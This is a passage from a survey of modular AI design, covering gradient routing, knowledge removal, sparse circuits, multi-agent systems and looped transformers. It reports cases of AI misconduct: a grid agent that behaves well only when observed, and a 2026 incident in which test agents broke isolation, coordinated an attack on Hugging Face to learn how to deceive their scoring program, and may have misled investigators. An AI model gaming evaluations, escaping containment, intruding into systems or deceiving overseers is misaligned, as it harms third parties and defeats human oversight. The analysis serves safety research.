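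Lee and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether one can split a trained classifier into parts that are easier to verify. Verification means proving mathematically that no input within some range produces a wrong answer, and it quickly becomes unmanageable as networks grow. Their definition of such a split sets numerical limits on how often the recombined parts may disagree with the original near its decision boundary, how much the parts may overlap and how large each may be.

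Each part scores a designated set of classes. Lee and colleagues find the parts by pruning the original network and then searching for counterexamples among inputs whose leading classes have nearly equal scores. Text-classifying transformers largely met the definition, and their smaller parts made verification more scalable. Image classifiers often failed to meet it near the boundary between classes. Saha and colleagues found separate directions for content and style in several families of image model, so a network can apparently separate two kinds of information without splitting cleanly by class.

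It is not obvious how to extend this to a model that writes text. Such a model is also a classifier, but its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and a separate part for each token would hardly help an auditor. The useful divisions would be by ability or subject, and someone would first have to define them.

### Deciding where a model learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that starts from a division of the network defined in advance. For each training example, the algorithm normally computes a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would most reduce the error on that example. Gradient routing multiplies chosen parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the update through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The whole network still runs on every example, but each example changes only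 the parameters that the designer allows.

Cloud and colleagues' simplest demonstration used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. During training, they let images of 0 to 4 update only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 only the other 16, and they added a penalty to discourage unnecessary activity. They then trained a new decoder on the second 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. This separation does not happen by default. When a network was trained on only one set of digits, a decoder could still reconstruct the other set from the numbers it produced.

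Language is harder to label than digits, and nobody can find every document that teaches a model about a given subject. Gradient routing is attractive mainly because incomplete labels can still work, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the reserved region, those features also help to predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and increasing its value made the model write about California.

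They tested removal on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons, routed selected tokens from these stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When all the stories were labeled, filtering the forest stories out of the training data made the removal hardest to undo. When some forest stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. However, the model became worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to the amount of data they had routed.

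The removal test gave a less clear result on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 of the MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on text related to biological weapons but by 1.939 on general educational text, so the model had clearly been using them for much more than virology. After 32 training steps on general text and a short attempt to restore the virology from two examples, the remaining increases were 0.182 on the weapons-related text and 0.032 on general text. The final result is selective only because the retraining repaired most of the general damage.

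Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. In a small simulated grid, the designers wanted an agent to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost. They could check which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost under observation and went to nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues routed the checked episodes to a diamond expert or a ghost expert, then used only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares under observation, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. However, the setting is tiny, and the method requires the remaining expert to act sensibly alone, which Cloud and colleagues do not expect in general.

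### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that blocks updates more strictly. They reserve some MLP neurons and an attention head in every layer for the knowledge they may want to remove. If that knowledge is biology, training treats each article in one of three ways.

| Label on the article | What runs | Which parameters change |
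|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole network | Only the reserved parameters |
| Not biology | The network with the reserved parameters at zero | Only the other parameters |
| None | The whole network | All parameters |

The original method usually blocked the gradient at the neurons' activity, which also altered the updates to earlier layers and could still let the labelled text change unreserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard the unwanted updates. The procedure in the table's middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. At the end, they permanently set the reserved parameters to zero.

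They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. The part reserved for Spanish needed only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To measure how much Spanish still reached the rest of the network, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to learn Spanish equally well. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the estimate was 965,000 tokens, so by this measure about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

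The leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 to 64 million parameters. To check the explanation, they also processed Spanish text without any masks, and it still produced much larger relative updates in the reserved parameters than English did. This supports absorption, although the sizes of the updates alone did not explain why so little Spanish leaked into the other parameters.

A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two data filters, a weak one that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. On general text it was slightly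 worse than an ordinary model, equivalent to losing about 5 or 6% of the training compute.

A model that performs badly at biology might still contain the knowledge in suppressed form. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology and counted the steps until each matched an ordinary model. A model whose knowledge they had suppressed after training with RMU, a standard method, needed 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the masked and strictly filtered models each needed 350, so by this measure masking came close to never having taught the subject.

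These models are small, though, and Spanish and encyclopaedia biology stand in for dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error because models this small do too poorly on tests of dangerous abilities for the results to mean much. They also expect that a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt. One advantage is that a single training run yields both a complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and a reduced model for everyone else.

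### Experts trained on separate data

Keeping the training data apart is a more direct way to separate parts. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes language models built from experts that several organisations can train independently, without sharing their data. A router based on the experts' subject areas then combines them without joint training. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert, and the influence of its data, without retraining the rest.

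The tests used public text plus seven specialised datasets that stood in for private ones. Adding the independently trained experts to one trained on public text improved results by an average of 41% in relative terms. The combined model also beat earlier methods of merging models by 10.1% on average. It did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of compute, so training the experts separately did not reduce performance in this comparison.

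If only one expert has trained on a publisher's archive, leaving that expert out removes whatever the model learned from the archive. This suits the intended purpose of respecting licences and permissions. It would be less useful for removing a dangerous ability, because the remaining experts may have learned some of the same subject from the public text.

Cloud and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they compared gradient routing with a design that has one expert for the stories to be removed and another for everything else. Only one expert ran on each story, so the second expert learned from any relevant stories that lacked labels, and the first never trained on them. As a result, deleting the first expert removed nothing unless every relevant story had a label. Strict separation protects against leakage from labelled data, but it seems to make labelling mistakes more harmful.

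### Specialists that rely on one another

Rossigneux and Haroun wanted specialised modules to form without anyone assigning subjects to them. They divided a layer of 512 neurons in a small image classifier into four groups. For each image, the network keeps the output of the most active group and sets the others to zero. Two extra training terms reward a clear winner for each image and an even distribution of wins across a batch. Training uses the class labels only in the ordinary classification error.

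On a set of 100 image classes, the classifier reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Knowing which group had won gave 0.65 nats of information about an image's class, out of a possible 1.39 with four groups. In an ordinary network, knowing the most active block of neurons gave 0.04 nats, and the figure for a network trained with the clusterability penalty was 0.05. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

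The removal test gave less favorable results. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, then deleted the groups one at a time. In the competitive network, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points on the deleted group's own classes and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. In an ordinary network cut into four blocks, the drops were 32.2 and 21.6, a gap of 10.6. Deletions did less damage to the other classes in the competitive network, and in the next layer its gap was much larger, at 18.2 against 6.8. But in the first layer they measured, the removal gap hardly changed even though the information about classes rose eighteenfold. Without the ordinary network for comparison, an 11-point gap would have looked like good evidence that the modular training had succeeded.

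Their most useful result for safety analysis comes from a control network with the same two training terms but with all four groups active on every image. The groups still specialised in recognisable kinds of image. But when Rossigneux and Haroun kept only the winning group at test time, accuracy dropped well below that of the network trained with one group active at a time. The groups in the control network had come to depend on one another, because they were always active together and training never required any of them to be sufficient alone.

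Activating more parts can also reduce accuracy. A network trained with one active group in each of two layers reached 59.4% accuracy when run that way, but only 36.2% when all the groups ran together. The parts suit the arrangement in which they trained, so testing a part in a different arrangement may reveal little about its normal role.

This may help explain why the two removal experiments on language models had different results. Cloud and colleagues trained their 0.7-billion-parameter model with the virology neurons always present, and deleting them made the model worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero for part of training, and removing them did little damage. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading, but it suggests that designers who want removable parts should train the network to work without them.

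### Removable parts and understood parts

Researchers can remove part of a network without understanding it, so modularity does not necessarily make networks easier to interpret, though it is often expected to. With selective masking, the reserved neurons hold most of the Wikipedia model's biology knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues could delete them successfully without knowing how they represent an enzyme or which facts they contain. In Rossigneux and Haroun's control network, by contrast, people can recognise what each group responds to but cannot rely on a group in isolation.

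A removable part can still help with oversight. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring the reserved region for strong activity, as a sign that the model is using the ability stored there. A developer could then restrict that ability to authorised users. This method doesn't require understanding what the neurons compute, but someone has to name the ability and label some examples before training, so it offers little protection against behaviour that nobody anticipated.

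The best evidence that a separable structure can also be understandable comes from networks with very few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while preserving performance on the task. The part that remained, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuits found in dense models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers instead deleted only the circuit from the full network, performance on the task fell severely.

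The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for its task, which is stronger evidence than most of the studies above provide for their parts. Unlike the two-way test that Saha and colleagues use, this test does not require other abilities to remain intact. The comparison also matches the models by prediction error without accounting for the compute used to train each one. A person has a much better chance of tracing every connection in a smaller circuit, but may still not understand it.

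*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, applies the idea to single weights. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters). Zero weights need no explanation, and a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually. The same was not true of the dense models. A single weight may still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits one kind of text could fail on another.

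Sparse connections made networks easier to understand because each part received few inputs and affected few others. Assigning knowledge to a region did not make the inside of that region any simpler. The sparse models also lose some language-modelling ability, which is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants the most capable system for a given budget.

One possible way around this is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes "bridges", linear maps that convert the dense model's internal vectors into the sparse model's and back at each layer. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. In principle, an auditor could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to change the corresponding computation in the dense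 one. But the two models might compute their answers differently even if the mixture predicts well, so the auditor would still have to check that the change has the expected effect in the dense model.

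## Systems assembled from several models and tools

Designers who want separable parts can also build them separately and connect them, instead of searching for boundaries inside one network. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI development naturally works this way. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and speech interpretation. Engineers know where each component ends because they assembled the system themselves.

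### Bounded services and open agencies

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Only the collection as a whole is general, partly because some of its services develop new services. Drexler proposed it in his report as an alternative to the common assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals.

Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. The system receives a text, returns a translation and is finished. It may need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well. But Drexler argues that if developers optimise it for quality and low cost, all its computation will go into translating, because anything else would be waste.

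Drexler also separates development from use. The deployed translator cannot change itself, so it stays the same between releases and developers can test it thoroughly before each one. He expects people to control the system by limiting the information and resources that each component receives, even though he doesn't expect them to understand the networks inside the components.

In the report, Drexler doubts that developers will train one network end to end, from raw input to final result, for every purpose. For example, a driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it would do better with a separate model of human behaviour trained on wider experience. This argument has only partly held up, because one network can now provide many of the services for which Drexler expected separate systems. A single language model can translate,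 write code and hold a conversation.

Drexler later adapted the idea to language models in *The Open Agency Model*. A person supplies a goal, several models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps under a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors report on progress so that the plan can change. For a holiday, one model might draft five itineraries while others check the prices and connections. The traveller picks an itinerary, and a booking agent with a spending limit makes the reservations.

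The plans have to be in a form that another component can act on, so they exist outside any network's internal vectors, and people may be able to read them. Drexler stresses that the proposal describes roles, and that one highly capable model could fill any or all of them. This makes the proposal easy to combine with present technology, but a model that criticises its own plans may overlook the mistakes it made in writing them.

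### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides a single agent into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how possible actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, a short-term memory stores states with their costs, and an actor proposes actions. The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

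To plan, the actor generates a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their scores. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the perception module's latest output.

Designers hard-wire one part of the cost module, and training cannot alter it. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs. This gives a safety analyst a definite place to look for what the agent's plans optimise, which a language model doesn't offer. However, the modules exchange abstract vectors, so people cannot read the world model's predictions directly. LeCun also wants every module to be differentiable, so training signals can pass between modules and adapt them to each other.

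Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, implements part of this design. It learned to perceive and predict from more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, in laboratories it had not seen before. It planned only by minimizing the distance between the predicted vectors and the vectors for a picture of the goal. It did not include the hard-wired drives, the critic or the configurator, which are the parts of the design that matter most for safety.

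### When several agents beat one

Most current multi-agent systems connect language models through text. In a common arrangement, a lead agent divides a task, gives the pieces to sub-agents (sometimes copies of itself) and combines their results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this is worth doing.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent directs and checks the others. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets sub-agents communicate directly. The study tested all five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 configurations after one model became unavailable. All the designs used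 the same tools and prompts and had matched computing budgets. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | One agent | Lead agent with sub-agents | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 63 (lead agent) |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 66 (debate) |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 35 (debate) |
| Fixing software faults | 52 | 51 | 51 (hybrid) |
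| Command-line work | 34 | 28 | 35 (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 35 (hybrid) |

The 80.8% relative gain in financial analysis comes from tasks that divide naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses a firm's operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and tended to search too narrowly.

Planning in Minecraft is sequential, and every team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the item. In a team, the lead agent assigned one sub-agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget for reasoning. Across all tasks and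 designs, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the support for it is weaker than that. Their regression tests the idea through the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which loses significance once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The single agent's score on its own stays significant, but this mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The table also has exceptions, such as office work, where debate helped even though one agent already scored 63%. However, the 45% rule was right in 94% of 16 combinations of model and task set, on software faults and command-line work.

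The study's most quoted figures are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower factor to the lead agent checking results before combining them. The factors estimate, from the records of each run, the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Failures rose from about 53% of tasks with one agent to 63% with independent agents, a factor of 1.2. Error amplification also did not predict performance by itself once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

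The results for software faults and command-line work are imprecise because they come from only 20 tasks per configuration, with a typical uncertainty of 20 percentage points either way. The paper also reports less than a third as many successes per token for teams with a lead agent, which is hard to reconcile with equal total budgets. The contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft is large enough to hold despite these problems.

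A side experiment on web search mixed strong and weak models from the same developer. For all three developers, teams with a weak lead and strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong lead and weak sub-agents. This could matter for oversight, because a developer might prefer to put a weaker, better-understood model in charge. With OpenAI's and Google's models, however, the teams with a weak lead and strong sub-agents did worse than all-strong teams.

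Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns for n agents as T = 2.72 (n + 0.5)^1.724, which gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team for developing web applications at about eight agents. At that size each agent used the fewest tokens, but total use was still rising, so the two results measure different things. In both studies, the turns or tokens used grew faster than the number of agents.

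### How teams of agents fail

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues examined run records from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. They called this classification the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42% of failures were specification problems, such as an agent disobeying its task description or repeating steps. Another 37% arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another told it or failed to ask for clarification. The remaining 21% were failures to check the work. These shares come from just over 200 runs, whereas *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a MAST dataset of more than 1,600, so the percentages may reflect only part of the data.

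Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. That is plausible for the failures between agents, but less convincing for an agent that repeats steps, which a better model would probably do less often.

Later work suggests that firmer boundaries between agents replace some failures with others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) covers systems in which each agent keeps its own private context. Some of the MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur in these systems, but they have failures that MAST does not include, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

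*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which checking went wrong when agents estimated probabilities together. In one, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The messages were readable in both cases, but they looked like agreement and confidence.

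### The argument for safety, and the objections

A system of this kind could have three advantages for safety. A tester can examine a narrow component more thoroughly than a general one. Components that communicate in text leave a record that people can read. And a person or another model can check results as they pass between components and stop a bad one before anything acts on it. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that these checks help. They found that single agents lost track of earlier information in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a lead agent.

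Readable records help only if people can tell warning signs from normal communication. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a classification of communication failures that could support early detection. But it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the same patterns appear in successful runs. The paper also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

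Choosing between readable plans may also give people less control than it seems to. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* points out that picking one plan out of four billion, far more than anyone could read, conveys only 32 bits (four bytes) of information about what the person wants, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. The commenter suggests having people repeatedly compare two revised plans, because each comparison adds one bit and guides the next revision. Written goals and comments convey far more information than a choice alone, so the objection applies mainly to systems where people only choose between plans.

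Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only advise people will lose out economically to systems that act. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It may also become more capable, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

Drexler replies that large projects already separate planning, deciding, doing and auditing for good reasons, and that merging them into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and little benefit. A commenter who defends his model adds that businesses will pay for checks when they are liable for the damage, but guesses that the checks would require 10 to 20 times as much hardware, a serious drawback where speed matters. In a passage quoted in the discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler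 accepts that dangerous agents could emerge easily and perhaps unavoidably.

Kim and colleagues' results give developers a reason to use one agent for sequential work, but they don't settle this dispute. A single agent can still have a narrow task, a budget and a supervisor. Gwern's argument is about removing those limits, which Kim and colleagues kept in place for every design.

*Joint training.* When a developer trains a planner and a critic together and rewards them for the final result, the planner can learn to phrase plans in ways the critic happens to favour, and the critic can come to rely on cues that only this planner produces. The two would then still be separate in the code, but neither would work as its description implies. Rossigneux and Haroun saw something similar inside a single network, where groups of neurons that were always active together became unable to work alone.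 Developers can avoid this by training the components separately, but they lose any performance that joint training would have added.

Components may also stop communicating in text. Kim and colleagues describe written messages as a basic source of cost and delay, and suggest that models might instead share their internal activity directly. This would make teams of models cheaper to run, but it would remove the written record that the safety argument relies on.

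Another commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argues that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe, just as a corporation can do harm although decent people work in it. For example, every component in an agency benefits from a larger budget, so the agency may push for more resources even if no component plans to. Drexler had raised a version of this problem in 2019, when he warned that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour and called for further study of how to avoid it. The commenter also notes that a designer could give a single agent a budget, a deadline and a supervisor, so some of the advantages Drexler claims come from those limits and do not require dividing the system into parts.

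### Promises between components

Engineers have a method for showing that safe parts do make a safe whole, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part comes with a contract in which it promises that its output will have some property, provided that its input has another. Suppose that part M₁ guarantees property A for any input, and part M₂ guarantees property G whenever its input has property A. If M₁ feeds M₂, the combination guarantees G:

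⟨any input⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩ together give ⟨any input⟩ M₁ then M₂ ⟨G⟩.

In the electricity-bill program, the pricing function could guarantee an amount in euros for any valid meter reading, and the tax function could guarantee the correct total for any amount in euros. An engineer can then verify each function separately, without testing every combination. If the pricing function's contract specifies cents instead, the two contracts don't match, and the engineer finds the error before running the program.

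Loops, such as those formed by agents that exchange messages in rounds, require more care. If two parts each meet their guarantee only as long as the other does, both guarantees can fail together. The engineer then has to show that the system starts correctly, and that each part will meet its guarantee at the next step if the other has met its own so far.

All of this becomes much harder when the input is free text. A program can check that an input is an amount in euros, but not that it is an accurate and complete summary of a company's filings. The obvious checker for the summary is another language model, which has no guarantee of its own. Testers also cannot try every message a model might receive, so any guarantee about its behavior is only a success rate on the messages they tried. Messages can also contain instructions, so a bad input may lead the receiving model to do a different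 task altogether.

A model can fail to follow even a contract about format. *MASLab* (2025) analyses one multi-agent method in which a model must list, in a fixed format, the agents to use. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on one set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. This was an unusually bad case with a small model, and newer models probably do better. Strict formats are still useful because a program can reject messages that break them, but a correctly formatted message can be false.

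### Ten parts at 99%

If the parts of a system meet their contracts only most of the time, the whole system can fail much more often than any one part. Suppose a task passes through ten parts, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and the task fails if any part does. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With a hundred such parts, the probability drops to about 37%.

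Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. This helps in a simple chain. If ten parts each succeed 99% of the time and all fail on the same inputs, the chain also succeeds 99% of the time. However the failures are related, the chain's success rate cannot fall below 90%. But these figures assume that testers measured each part on the inputs it will receive in use, including unusual ones produced by other parts.

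When models in a system share weaknesses, their checks on each other become less reliable. Suppose a worker model makes an error in 1% of cases and a checker model misses one error in ten. If the checker's misses are independent of the worker's errors, only 0.1% of cases end in an undetected error. If the checker is a copy of the worker, it may miss exactly the errors the worker makes, and in the worst case the full 1% go undetected.

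Voting has the same weakness. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to make systems reliable through redundancy and consensus. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always fail together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, so the two extra agents use more compute without improving accuracy. Letting the agents confer before they vote can make them even less independent, as happened when criticism eliminated the correct minority view.

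Central training increases this problem. Drexler recommends pooling the experience of many deployed copies, as makers of self-driving cars do, so that a correction found through one copy reaches all of them, but the copies also share any error that nobody has found yet.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within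 about five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to deceive the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents developed a team structure that no designer had given them. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

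The group also achieved things that the investigators judged even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the others. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed what the group could do, or that an agent would risk its own task for the group.

In assume-guarantee terms, every test of a single agent assumed that it would receive no messages from other agents. Once that assumption was false, the findings no longer applied, even if they had been accurate. Analysts of components therefore also have to look for connections that the design does not show, which can run through any storage or service that two components share.

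The messages were mostly readable, but there were far too many for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, so copies of the model were checking other copies, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

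About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. One would expect agents with the same parameters to behave this uniformly, but they were also reading the same messages. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which the investigation did not examine.

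Drexler argues that deliberate diversity among AI systems can almost guarantee that attempts to collude will fail. The incident is a poor test of that claim, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model and the rest came from the same developer. It does show that keeping such agents in separate compartments is not enough when the compartments share infrastructure.

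## Looped transformers: reusing the same layers to compute for longer

A looped transformer computes for longer by running the same layers several times for each token, which adds no parameters. A team of models computes for longer by making more calls and passing text between models, but a looped transformer keeps its intermediate results in vectors, so there is no text record of them.

### Why depth limits serial work

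*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) illustrates the limit with a puzzle. A prompt lists the links of a closed chain of 16 numbered points in shuffled order, such as "6 leads to 2", "3 leads to 11", "2 leads to 9" and "11 leads to 6". The model has to say which point lies four steps from 3. The answer is 9 (3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9), and the model can look up each link only once it knows where the previous one ends. An attention module can do one such lookup, but a lookup that depends on its result must happen in a later layer.

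Because each layer processes all positions at once, a transformer can compute where every position's point leads in two steps, then in four, then in eight, so each further layer can double the distance covered. But a longer chain still needs more layers, and an ordinary transformer applies the same number of layers to every token.

One remedy is to write "11, 6, 2" as a chain of thought, since each written token starts a new pass through the whole stack. The other is to apply some of the layers again. Effective depth counts every repeated layer each time it runs:

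effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. Its effective depth is 4 × 48 = 192 layers.

Looping saves memory for parameters but hardly any arithmetic, because running 48 layers four times takes about as much computation as running 192 different layers once. Each loop also produces its own attention data for every earlier token, which a model normally keeps in memory, so Ouro would need four times as much memory for this data with four loops. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's data while writing its answer, with almost no drop in its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Keeping only the first loop's data cut the score from 79% to 19%.

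### From the Universal Transformer to Loopie

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that it applied a single layer over and over. The table lists four later models.

| Model | Parameters | Distinct layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 8, of which 4 loop | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B (2025) | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
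| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie-20B-A2B (July 2026) | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 27 | 2 | 54 |

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a model called Huginn on 800 billion tokens. Two layers prepare the input, four layers loop, and two more turn the result into a prediction. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32, so that users could later choose how much computation to use.

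After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 9.0% of the GSM8K problems, while an unlooped model with the same number of parameters, trained the same way, solved 1.8%. With only one loop, Huginn solved none. But training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer, so the unlooped model needed far less computation.

Geiping and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between Huginn and OLMo-2-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. When tested, both models had been trained on 800 billion tokens, and both solved about 28% of GSM8K. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OLMo scored 59% and Huginn 31%, where guessing gives 25%. OLMo's training data were more carefully curated, which probably explains some of the gap, but the pattern fits what later studies found about knowledge.

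Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro-2.6B on 7.7 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a dense model three times its size. Before special training in reasoning, Ouro scored 90.9% on 500 competition mathematics problems, against 62.3% for Qwen3-8B, but it scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The claim that Ouro matches an 8-billion-parameter model holds less well for the versions trained to reason at length. On the 2025 problems from a selective American mathematics exam, Ouro scored 50.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 66.7%.

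The two models also had different training data, and the last stage of Ouro's included many worked solutions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of looping. Smaller controlled experiments do that better. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to memorise invented biographies, looped and unlooped models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. But looping helped with nested arithmetic that the models had to solve without writing out steps. On the longest expressions, three layers looped four times reached 92% accuracy, compared with 35% for twelve distinct layers and 11% for three layers without looping. Looping seems to help a model combine what it knows without increasing how much it can store.

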